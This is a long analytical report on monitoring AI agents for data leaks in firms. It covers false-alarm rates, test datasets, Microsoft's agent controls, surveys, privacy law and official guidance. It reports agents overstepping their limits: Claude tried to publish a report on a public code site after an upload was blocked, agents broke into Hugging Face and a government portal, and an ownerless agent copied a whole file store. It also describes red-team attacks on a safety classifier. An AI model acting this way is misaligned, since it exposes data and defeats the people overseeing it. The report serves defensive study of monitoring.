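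Fixed rules can also handle the simplest cases without a model. In *StepShield* (2026), they settled 74 per cent of an agent's steps and cut the cost of monitoring by about the same percentage. The saving hardly changed when the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1 to 20 per cent, because it depends mainly on how complicated the harmless work is.

Delay is harder to reduce. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured a 27-billion-parameter monitor that reasons before it answers. On one high-end chip, the monitor took 33 seconds per action, while the agents took 6 to 30 seconds per turn. It also used 4 to 64 times as much computing power as the agents. Reading an agent's internal signals took less than 20 millionths of a second, but a firm that uses a closed model cannot read them.

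### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A false alarm does less harm if the monitor sends the agent back to try something else. In Anthropic's system, the agent receives the reason for a block and usually finds another way to do the task. The system prompts the user to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Analysts do not have to review most false alarms, so a firm may be able to tolerate a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent. At that rate, however, a million checks would still produce about 4,000 wrong blocks.

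One of the blocked actions would have leaked a report. Claude could not upload the report to an internal drive at Anthropic, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

If a block ends the whole session, false alarms do much more damage, because a long session gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. Over n harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

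1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of harmless actions has a 55 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm over 200 of them. This assumes that errors are independent, but real ones tend to cluster. At Raghav's more lenient setting, the probe caught 82 per cent of leaking replies and wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent of replies in sessions where the agent kept the secret. Stopping the agent at the first flag would have ended 59 per cent of those sessions.

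Reviewing actions afterwards avoids these interruptions and can be cheaper, since Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait. Blocking therefore makes most sense for the few actions that send sensitive data out, where a later review would come too late.

### Why nobody knows the real accuracy

A firm can measure a monitor's false-positive rate on its own traffic. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so staff only have to check the ones that the monitor flags. By the 3/n rule used earlier, if about 30,000 harmless sessions raise no alarm, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.01 per cent. A firm with 10,000 sessions a day would have that many sessions in three days.

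The detection rate is much harder to measure because it requires real leaks, and few firms have confirmed any. Even Anthropic could test its classifier on only 52 real cases of Claude overstepping, not all of them leaks. The measured miss rate was 17 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

Firms also rarely share the data they have. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to find employees who misuse their access. The researchers published the core code, but Google's activity data was too sensitive to release. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, needed public collections of security alerts and had to create or extend six of the eight they used.

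Researchers mostly test monitors on invented leaks rather than real ones. Some are too easy to catch. Raghav's secrets were random strings that the agent copied exactly, so a simple text filter would also have caught them. Others may be too hard. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases that Anthropic considers more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real detection rate could be higher or lower than the rate in either kind of test.

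### The CERT dataset

Research on human insiders has had the same problem for years. Most studies use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, the simulated logs mentioned earlier. It records logins, emails, web traffic, and the use of files and removable drives at an imaginary organisation. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) found no comprehensive public real-world dataset that could replace it.

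Version 4.2 is popular because it has the most insiders. *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021) describes it as 500 days of activity by 1,000 users, 70 of them insiders who each follow one of three scenarios. Malicious activity makes up 1.278 per cent of the data. At that base rate, a monitor with a 95 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-positive rate has a precision of 55 per cent, compared with 0.09 per cent in the example above.

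The simulated employees are also too predictable. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that CERT's designers generated normal activity by random sampling, and that real staff behave far less uniformly. A detector may therefore raise more false alarms at a real firm than on this data. Even on CERT's data, studies often report false-positive rates of around 1 per cent, which would be unacceptable at Google.

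*OrgForge-IT* (2026) lists four other weaknesses. The dataset's logs may not agree with one another, and they omit some kinds of attack, such as social engineering. Researchers cannot generate new cases for a different size or type of organisation. The dataset also predates language models and lacks material such as chat threads and project tickets. *Chimera* (2025) adds that the text in the dataset's logs has little meaning, although the daily patterns look normal. That is a serious defect for testing a monitor that judges an agent by reading its request.

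*OrgForge-IT* and *Chimera* each offer a synthetic replacement for CERT, and stressing CERT's faults strengthens the case for a replacement. Their data has richer text than CERT's, but the thefts in it are still invented.

### Raising the base rate

The usual reply to Axelsson's argument is that a firm can concentrate on the sessions where a leak would be most likely or do the most harm. Suppose that 50,000 of the million daily sessions read highly sensitive data and send something outside, and that these contain eight of the ten leaks. The base rate in these sessions is 16 times higher than in the full million. A monitor with a 95 per cent detection rate and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate would raise about 58 alarms a day, with a precision of 13 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent. Checking them would take ten hours instead of 168, but nobody would look for the other two leaks.

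Context can narrow the search further, for example to agents working for employees who have resigned. It can also make the monitor more accurate. After Apollo's attacks, Anthropic gave its classifier more information, including whether a code repository was public or private. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent on those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic had not seen.

Grouping alerts can also make a weak monitor more useful. Uetz and colleagues tested risk-based alerting, which scores each alert partly by what else has happened to the same user or computer. The best versions ranked a real alert above a false one 92 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72 per cent for ranking by severity alone. The tests used cyberattacks with several steps, which tend to trigger several rules, whereas an agent that leaks a file in one email might trigger only one.

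*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to responding to every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting for a second alarm can save work when an intruder is still exploring, but it is a poor choice when the first alarm concerns an email about to be sent.

Google's Facade shows how much a firm can detect with few investigations. It learns which documents, databases and internal sites people in each job normally use, then adds up each person's unusual activity over a week. To test it, 15 volunteers spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. In a company with more than 100,000 employees, analysts who checked the ten highest-ranked people each day would have found three or four of the volunteers. Finding most types of attack by checking individual events would have taken thousands of reviews a day.

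A system can therefore be useful while missing most attackers, if the firm has other defences, as Google does. Facade does not yet work for AI agents because it describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers. It also cannot detect someone who steals files they normally work with, and it would have the same problem with an agent that leaks the customer report it was asked to write.

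## What monitoring of AI agents do firms have now?

As of December 2026, firms can buy products that list many of their AI agents and record part of what those agents do. Judging whether an agent is leaking data is harder. Microsoft began previewing its risk score for agents only in November, and there is little independent evidence that any of these products catches leaks. OpenAI and Uber built their own monitors, but firms without similar engineering staff depend on what vendors sell.

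### Three meanings of "visibility"

Vendors and surveys often use the word "visibility" for three different abilities: knowing which agents exist, recording what they do, and judging whether data is leaking.

In the earlier example, the account manager's agent opened 4,000 customer records and emailed a two-page report to an outside address. With an inventory of agents, the security team would know the agent was on the laptop and who used it. A full activity record would also show the request, the database reads and the email, but someone would still have to judge whether the email was a leak.

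A firm can rarely keep a full record of an agent it does not know about, and a monitor cannot judge actions that nobody recorded. If leaks are spread evenly across agents, the share that the firm catches is roughly:

share caught = share of agents known × share of those recorded × share of recorded leaks detected

If a firm knows about 80 per cent of its agents, keeps usable records for half of those, and has a monitor that catches 90 per cent of the leaks in the records, it would catch 36 per cent of all leaks. A perfect monitor would raise that to only 40 per cent, while keeping usable records for every known agent would raise it to 72 per cent.

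Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a report for business leaders, lists four things a firm should know: which agents exist, who owns them, what systems and data they touch, and how they behave. The list covers taking inventory of agents and recording what they do, but not judging whether they are leaking data.

### One agent under Microsoft's controls

Microsoft's October 2026 release is meant to provide all three abilities. Abdo (2026) introduced it in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, nine days after Nadella's essay on models as insider risks. The controls are part of Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription that combines office and security software, and Project Perception, a set of AI agents for security teams.

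Suppose the account manager installs Claude Code on a Windows laptop and asks it for a report on one customer. Microsoft's software first has to find the agent. It can now recognise 60 types of local agent, up from 25, according to *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026). The list includes Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Microsoft started in May with an agent called OpenClaw, and *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reported that the list was growing to 65.

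A longer list of known agents does not help firms find home-made ones, which have no product name. In the laptop test by Canale and Soulis, searching for known names found none of the 12 agents. Riley reports that Microsoft's sensors also find some unknown agents, but the number of listed types does not show how many others the sensors miss.

Microsoft's device-management tool, Intune, can mark the laptop as noncompliant if the firm has not approved Claude Code. The laptop then loses access to company data (Burgerhout, 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*). This is a blunt response because it also prevents the account manager from using that laptop to reach company data.

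If the firm has approved the agent, Microsoft can give the agent its own identity. Systems that support separate identities for agents can log the agent's actions separately from the account manager's, and the firm can restrict the agent without locking out the account manager.

The next control, Dynamic Permissions, is meant to give the agent only the access it needs for one task, and only until the task ends. The agent can never have more authority than the account manager. It might receive one customer's record, so a planted instruction to collect the other 3,999 would fail. As with any narrow permissions, somebody has to work out what access each request needs. Microsoft (2026) announced a related preview that extends temporary administrator privileges to AI agents.

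In *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, Bradley (2026) describes an early trial of the feature, run in a test account on 17 November, that found large gaps. Bradley is a technical architect who holds Microsoft's MVP award for outside experts. The preview searched for excessive permissions and let administrators name pairs of roles that no agent may hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. But it did not support many types of resource, and for some applications it reported "Unable to check". Bradley expects almost no firms to adopt it in its present form. The trial covered only permissions, so it does not show whether Microsoft's controls would catch a leak.

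Dynamic Agent Risk gives each agent a risk score and updates it using signals from Microsoft's identity, endpoint, cloud and network tools. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended, for example when an agent with overly broad permissions starts opening other customers' records.

This part of the release comes closest to determining whether data is leaking. It should work best when an agent departs from a clear request. It could catch a dishonest account manager's request only if the firm had specified in the system which records the job requires. Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, wrote at the launch that future controls should explain why an agent acts.

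As the score rises, Dynamic Conditional Access reduces what the agent may do. According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), the agent might be limited to read access, lose some of its data and network routes, lose its temporary rights early, or have to wait for a verified person to approve important actions. At the highest scores, the system isolates or stops the agent.

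Removing write access first makes sense for an agent that might delete or corrupt files. It does less to prevent a leak, because the agent can still collect records and send them out, even through read-only web access. To stop a leak, the firm would have to restrict network routes or outgoing email at the same time. The score would also have to change before the agent sends its email, which might be only seconds after it reads the last record.

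A change in the score also prompts Microsoft's "Guardian Agents" to investigate. They can recommend containment or impose it themselves, under rules that people set. They might search thousands of log entries faster than an analyst, but they are AI models judging other AI models, and Nadella had warned against relying on that alone. Microsoft therefore places some of the other limits outside the models. An agent can run in a Microsoft Execution Container, a sealed environment that Microsoft monitors from outside, so the agent should not be able to switch the monitoring off.

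### What is available and what it costs

The longest-established parts of agent monitoring cover inventory and access. Microsoft made Agent 365, its central register and control system for agents, generally available on 1 May (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft also told administrators that access rules and risk protection for agents would follow from July (*New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents*, 2026).

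At Ignite, its November conference, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. That figure does not show how many agents remain unregistered, or how many of the registered agents anyone checks for leaks.

Most of the controls that the account manager's agent would meet are less mature:

| Control | Latest reported status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
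| Discovery of local agents | Available on Windows, preview on Macs | Digital Matters, October |
| Blocking laptops with unapproved agents | Preview | Burgerhout, November |
| Identities for agents built on other makers' platforms | Preview, with the rollout due to finish in December | Microsoft, November |
| Dynamic Permissions | Preview | Bradley, November |
| Dynamic Agent Risk | Preview | Microsoft, November |
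| Dynamic Conditional Access | Private preview | GeekWire, cited by Digital Matters, October |
| Guardian Agents | Announced without a release date | Digital Matters, October |

Microsoft's Perception security platform left preview in November. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four "blue team" agents, which detect attacks, and a Recon Agent as generally available. Burgerhout reviewed Microsoft's device-management announcements at Ignite and found that almost all were previews or private previews. Because most customers cannot try a private preview, Burgerhout treats private previews as a sign of Microsoft's direction and would leave them out of a rollout plan.

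Digital Matters puts the price of E7 at $99 per user per month. For a firm with 1,000 users, that is about $1.2 million a year, although the subscription also covers much besides agent security. A firm can instead buy Agent 365 as an add-on and pair it with one of Microsoft's endpoint security plans. The basic register of agents comes with Microsoft's cheaper business subscriptions, so a small firm can start an inventory without buying the rest.

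Microsoft sells the controls it recommends as well as agents that create the need for them. Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026) describes the new controls as a way for customers to build on their "existing investment in Microsoft 365 E7". A buyer should want test results from someone other than Microsoft, although its commercial interest does not make its warning false.

### Other places to observe an agent

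Competing products collect evidence in different places, and this limits what each can detect. DTEX, the company behind the Cowork simulations, uses a sensor on the employee's computer. SecurityInfoWatch's *DTEX Expands AI Risk Management Platform to Secure Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reported in June that DTEX had added behavioural and autonomous security features. A sensor on the laptop can record files and connections no matter who made the agent, but it can record much less when the agent runs in a provider's cloud.

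Okta, which sells login systems, manages agents through their identities. It launched Okta for AI Agents on 30 April, and firms can use the product to discover, register and revoke agents, according to *AI Agents as the New Insider Threat* (2026), an article from the software vendor CloudEagle. Microsoft's identity system, Entra, has a similar function, which Microsoft's documentation describes as detecting "identity-based risks" on agents that use the company's own agent-identity platform. An agent that uses the account manager's login could fall outside that protection.

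Other products work inside business applications or on the network. eSecurity Planet's *Orchid Security Launches AI Readiness Controls to Detect Identity Drift* (2026), a press release, advertises continuous observation and "kill switches" within applications. Microsoft lists network-level controls among Entra's protections for agents. A network gateway can cover agents from any maker, including unapproved ones, if their traffic passes through it.

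The platform that runs an agent can provide the fullest record of its activity. For some platforms that connect to Agent 365, this record shows what someone asked the agent, what it did, which tools and other agents it called, and whether it succeeded. Anthropic offers similar records for Cowork if the firm turns on content capture. Each platform's records cover only its own agents, and the firm has to trust the platform to keep them accurately.

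The comparison below follows from where each kind of product collects its evidence, not from tests of the products:

| Source of evidence | Agents it can list | Activity it can record | Evidence for judging a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's computer | Agents on managed devices | Programs, files and connections | Files and destinations, often without the request |
| Identity system | Agents with their own identities | Logins and the services they reach | Little, because it does not cover content |
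| Business application | Agents that use the application | Records read or changed there | The data involved, but not where it goes next |
| Network gateway | Agents whose traffic it carries | Destinations, volumes and any decrypted content | Outgoing data, often without the request |
| Agent platform | Agents on that platform | Requests, tool calls and outcomes | The most, if the record includes content and recipients |

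An identity system provides the least evidence for judging whether data leaked, but it can help stop a leak. If the firm revokes the agent's access token, the agent loses access to every service that relies on that token. A firm could use the platform's record to judge whether the account manager's email was a leak, and the identity system to cut off the agent's access.

### The Trellix survey

*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Trellix, a security software company, of 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these officers, 95 per cent linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the previous 12 months, and 78 per cent include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. That definition is broader than the official definitions that refer only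 to people.

The 95 per cent figure is much higher than the few public cases would suggest. The difference may come partly from incidents that companies never disclosed and partly from the breadth of the question. Of the 600 companies, 587 had an insider incident of any kind, so nearly all of those 587 linked an autonomous system to at least one incident. A "link" could mean that an agent leaked a file, or only that an employee used an agent while stealing one. Pogorelec points out that the figure does not show how many incidents were serious.

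Pogorelec gives two examples of serious incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face and a case in June in which an AI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal, including non-public files. Both agents entered another organisation's systems, so neither case shows a firm's own agent leaking that firm's data.

In Trellix's figures, AI and other autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28 per cent of incidents, careless or accidental actions by trusted users for 43 per cent, and deliberate abuse by those users for 29 per cent. The wording suggests that Trellix averaged each company's percentages, in which case 28 per cent may not be the share of all incidents. For example, if autonomous systems accounted for 1 of one company's 2 incidents and 10 of another's 200, the average would be 27.5 per cent, but they would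 account for only 11 of the 202 incidents, or about 5 per cent.

The survey also found that 63 per cent of security chiefs lack enough visibility into how employees use AI tools. Since 95 per cent linked an autonomous system to an incident, at least 58 per cent must have both done so and lacked that visibility. These companies may have missed other incidents, or blamed an agent for something an employee did. The survey found that 52 per cent of respondents had not implemented an insider-risk strategy. That question covered all insider risk, so many of these companies may also be poorly prepared for dishonest employees.

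### Fifteen hours and 67 days

Trellix's respondents estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes eight more. The Ponemon study found that containing one takes an average of 67 days, or about 1,600 hours. The difference is not evidence that firms have become 100 times faster, or that they handle agents faster than they handle people.

The two figures can describe the same incident. Suppose a firm discovers the departing engineer's upload after seven hours and closes her account eight hours later. It has detected and responded to the incident in 15 hours. If the firm then spends two months recovering the files and confirming that no copies remain, containment takes about 60 days.

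The surveys also cover different incidents. Ponemon selected organisations with at least one material incident, while Trellix asked about insider incidents more generally, and minor ones may take less time to resolve. Trellix's figure also relies on security chiefs' own reports of how long the work takes. Neither average includes leaks that nobody noticed.

### What adoption figures leave out

Microsoft's figures on the spread of agents have a similar problem. *Cyber Pulse* reports that more than 80 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use active agents built with Microsoft's simple tools for making them. The figure comes from Microsoft's own usage data for 28 days in November 2025. An agent counted as active if it was in production and had interacted with a user or run on its own at least once, so the percentage shows that most of these companies have agents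 but not how much work the agents do.

*Cyber Pulse* also draws on a survey of 1,725 data security leaders in July and August 2025. The survey found that only 47 per cent of organisations were putting in place security controls specific to generative AI. It also found that 29 per cent of employees had used unapproved agents for work, but the respondents were security leaders, so this is not a direct count of what employees did.

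The 47 per cent is hard to interpret because a "control" could serve any of the three abilities. One firm might have a list of approved agents, another might store every prompt, and a third might check outgoing email for leaks. All three could answer yes, but only the third might stop the account manager's report. The 63 per cent in the Trellix survey is equally hard to interpret, because a security chief who lacks visibility might be missing an inventory, activity records or both.

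A survey could separate inventory, recording and judging leaks by asking for a number on each. For inventory, it could ask how many previously unknown agents the firm found in its last search. For recording, it could ask for the share of agent sessions for which an analyst could retrieve the request, the tool calls and the recipient of any outgoing data. For judging leaks, it could ask how many transfers of harmless marked files the firm caught in its last test. A firm that had never run such a test could not give a number, and that would be more informative than a yes to the question about controls.

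## Why do firms not have better monitors?

The two explanations with the most direct evidence are that firms depend on their suppliers for the records a monitor needs, and that in many firms nobody has the job of checking agents for leaks. Weak incentives probably matter too. Privacy law makes monitoring slower and more expensive but doesn't forbid it. There are also technical problems, such as false alarms and the shortage of real leaks to test monitors on.

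Some security specialists think firms don't need special monitors yet. They argue that agents only inherit the access problems firms already have, so firms should fix those first.

### Ownership

Suppose the account manager's agent emails one customer's report to another customer. The security operations centre sees no sign of an intruder. IT installed the agent and sees it running normally. The insider-risk team knows the account manager but has never heard of the agent, and it works from official definitions that refer to a person. The head of sales asked for the agent but cannot read its logs. Each has part of the evidence, but nobody has told any of them to look for such a leak.

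Surveys suggest that firms disagree about who is responsible for AI agents. When an agent does something unwanted, 28 per cent of organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25 per cent development or engineering, and 18 per cent business or product owners, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* Another 15 per cent are unsure. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 15 per cent of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

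Most companies do have an executive in charge of AI in general. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports on a survey of security chiefs by IANS, which sells security advice, and Artico Search, which recruits executives. Between 15 and 19 per cent said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Where someone was, the role varied with the size of the company:

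| Company revenue | Security chiefs surveyed | Security chief accountable | Chief information officer accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

At the largest companies, the executive accountable for AI was most often a chief AI officer or head of AI (22 per cent). That executive is therefore seldom the one who runs security monitoring.

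In TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*, Rob Juncker of the security company Mimecast described what can happen when an agent has no owner. An employee built an agent to gather research and gave it their own login. The agent went through the organisation's entire OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, and copied the data to a cloud storage account. The employee then left, but IT did not disable the login and the agent kept running. Security tools eventually detected an unusual number of automated requests. Juncker did not name the organisation, so outsiders cannot check the details, and Mimecast has a commercial interest in such stories.

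The person blamed for a leak may also lack the power to prevent it. Davison's *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (2026) reports on an IBM study of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of whom said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns of the same problem for security chiefs.

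In Zorz (2026), *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, another security company, proposes dividing responsibility for AI agents. The business leader who approved an agent would be responsible for the results of its work, and the security chief for the limits on its access and the means to stop it. Nandakumara adds that financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect firms to name a person accountable for AI. The proposal still leaves open who watches for leaks, and someone has to notice a leak before anyone can stop the agent.

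None of these surveys compares monitoring at firms that have a clear owner for it with monitoring at firms that don't. A firm may also have no owner because it has found no monitor worth buying, in which case the lack of an owner is partly an effect of the lack of good monitors. Having an owner is also not enough, since OpenAI had staff on call to handle alarms about its agents before the July break-in, and they misread an early one.

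### Privacy and employment law

A monitor often needs to read what an employee asked an agent to do in order to tell a leak from ordinary work. But an account manager who asks an agent for a customer report might also ask it to draft a note to HR about a medical appointment, and a monitor that reads every request would read that one too.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows this kind of monitoring under conditions:

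| GDPR rule | What it means for a monitor |
|---|---|
| Lawful basis | The firm usually relies on its "legitimate interests" and has to weigh them against the employee's rights. Consent rarely works, because staff cannot freely refuse their employer. |
| Purpose limitation | The firm cannot simply reuse records it collected to find leaks to rate employees' performance. |
| Data minimisation | The firm collects only what it needs to find leaks. |
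| Storage limitation | The firm deletes the records when it no longer needs them. |
| Transparency | The firm tells staff what it collects and why. |
| Impact assessment | The firm assesses the risks before it starts monitoring that is likely to threaten people's rights. |

Under data minimisation, a firm can collect requests if its purpose requires them. In the earlier example of the exported customer list, a monitor given only the tool calls gave an audit and two leaks the same score. A firm that gets the same result in its own tests has a good argument for collecting the requests as well. It could limit the intrusion by having software read every request and showing staff only the ones the software flags.

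In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, ruled in favour of an employee whose company had dismissed him after reading his messages. It did so because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him about the monitoring or had a good enough reason for it. The ruling did not ban employers from reading messages.

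German firms with a works council, a body that staff elect to represent them, may also need its agreement before using a monitor. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A monitor that stores employees' requests would almost certainly qualify. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

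The same rule can discourage firms from keeping records at all. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. One reason the court gave was that the employer could not see what staff typed and so could not use the tool to monitor them. Such an employer avoids negotiating with the works council, but it has no record of staff activity if data leaks.

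These laws add cost and delay, but there is little evidence that they explain the shortage of monitors. European firms already run data loss prevention tools on employees' email under the same rules. American employers generally have more freedom to read work accounts, yet they also lack independently tested products.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will impose monitoring and logging duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, a deployer of such a system must monitor how it operates, assign competent people to oversee it and report serious incidents. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system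 at work.

These duties are not yet in force. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules that year, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 those bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

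An agent that ranks job applicants would then count as high-risk, but one that writes sales reports probably still would not. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a firm takes on a provider's obligations if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. A firm that used a general office agent to screen applicants could therefore become responsible for logging features that only the supplier can change.

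The Act could also make some monitors harder to deploy. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a monitor that scores employees' requests for signs of theft might be covered. A filter that only checks whether an email contains another customer's data probably would not be.

The logging duty may not produce the evidence an analyst needs, because it does not specifically require logging the text of every request. Retention could also be too short, since Microsoft keeps logs of other companies' AI applications for at most 180 days, slightly less than six months.

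### Incentives and liability

A firm soon notices when an agent saves its sales staff hours of work, but it may never notice when the agent leaks data. Zorz describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 62 per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Many may also think they have solved the problem, since 84 per cent said they could see what AI systems can access, but only 49 per cent could audit every action an agent takes.

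Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a February survey of 300 business leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Ninety-seven per cent expected a serious security or fraud incident involving an AI agent within a year, but on average 6 per cent of security budgets went to that risk. That figure looks low but could be reasonable, because nobody knows what share of a firm's losses agents cause.

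A simple calculation shows why a firm might decide against a monitor. Its yearly gain from buying one is roughly:

gain = n × L × s × d − C

Here n is the number of leaks a year, L is the harm from each, s is the share of that harm the firm bears, d is the share of leaks the monitor prevents, and C is the monitor's yearly cost, including analysts. Suppose a firm has two leaks a year that each do $1 million of harm, mostly to customers whose data gets out. The firm bears 30 per cent of the harm, and a monitor that costs $700,000 would prevent 80 per cent of the leaks:

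2 × $1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.8 − $700,000 = −$220,000

With two leaks a year, the monitor would prevent $1.6 million of harm, but the firm would lose $220,000 by buying it. With ten leaks a year, the firm would gain $1.7 million. A firm without a monitor has no good way to tell whether it has two leaks or ten.

Disclosure laws only partly correct this. The GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives a firm 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The firm must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The 72 hours start when the firm becomes aware of the breach, so a firm that detects more leaks has more to report. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material. A leaked product design contains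 no personal data and may not be material to a large company, so the public may never hear of it.

However, a firm that stays ignorant of breaches still takes a legal risk. The GDPR also requires appropriate security, and a regulator can penalise a firm that failed to provide it. The regulation's preamble refers to measures for establishing immediately whether a breach has occurred.

Responsibility for a leak can fall on the model provider, the maker of the agent software or the firm that uses it. If the account manager's agent sends a report to the wrong customer, the provider can say it never promised that the model would be free of mistakes, and the software maker can say its program carried out a valid tool call. Both can point out that the firm chose what the agent could access.

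Contracts partly settle in advance what a supplier must do about a leak and how much of the loss it bears. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data for a firm must have a contract that commits it to follow the firm's instructions, protect the data, help with breaches and provide information for audits. The supplier must also report breaches it learns of, but it may not know that a customer's agent emailed the wrong person. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $200,000 a year for an agent and loses $5 million through it might have to bear $4.8 million itself.

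In an ordinary leak, the firm that deployed the agent will usually have to answer to its customers first. But the GDPR also lets people claim compensation from a supplier that broke its own duties, and California is suing OpenAI over the July attack. Nandakumara therefore goes too far in saying that "the vendor is never the answer" when an agent causes harm.

Divided responsibility cannot fully explain why firms lack better monitors, because a firm bears most of the harm when an agent leaks the firm's own designs. In the example above, raising the firm's share of the harm, s, from 0.3 to 1 turns the loss of $220,000 into a gain of $900,000. If firms monitor agents that handle their designs no better than agents that handle customer data, uncertainty about the number of leaks is the more likely explanation.

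### Dependence on suppliers

Suppose a firm wants an alarm whenever an agent sends one customer's data to another customer. The alarm needs a record of what the agent read, what it sent and who received it. If the firm uses Cowork, agents from Copilot Studio and an agent it built itself, that evidence comes in three forms. Cowork and Copilot Studio each have their own logging gaps, and the firm's own agent logs whatever its developers chose to log.

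Security staff would have to build and maintain three versions of the same alarm. If a supplier changed its log format, one version could stop working without anyone noticing.

The firm also cannot inspect a closed model to find out for itself why the model chose a particular recipient.

The evidence for this explanation is strong because the suppliers' own documentation describes many of the gaps. But some of the dependence is the customer's choice. A firm can turn on content capture in Cowork, limit the number of agent products it uses and make complete logs a condition of purchase. Uber built its own software to collect records from its staff's agents. Better access to records would not solve the whole problem, since OpenAI can inspect its own models and still took a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

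### Official guidance

Government agencies published a lot of advice on agent security in 2026, but little of it is about detecting leaks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most detailed, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. One line, in a section aimed mainly at developers and vendors, recommends "data loss prevention controls specifically tuned to AI agent behaviours". The guidance does not explain how to tune the controls or how many leaks they should catch.

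For firms that operate agents, the guidance recommends several measures that would also help with leaks. Firms should monitor tool calls and reasoning as well as outputs, compare behaviour with a baseline, and raise an alarm when an agent's actions do not match its stated intentions. A person should approve risky steps, such as sending data out of the network. The guidance also warns that a faulty tool could leak data without anyone noticing. In July, a shorter publication by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on live monitoring, alerts and logs, and on having a way to halt an agent.

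Under the joint guidance, organisations should also use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed this advice would have much less to lose from a leak, but it could not let an agent prepare reports from confidential customer records.

In October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, because an executive order in September changed the government's term. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they "may also apply to deployers".

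The practices focus on "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's rules or security measures by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. These include misaligned actions and some mistakes, but not leaks caused by prompt injection, and probably not leaks ordered by a dishonest employee.

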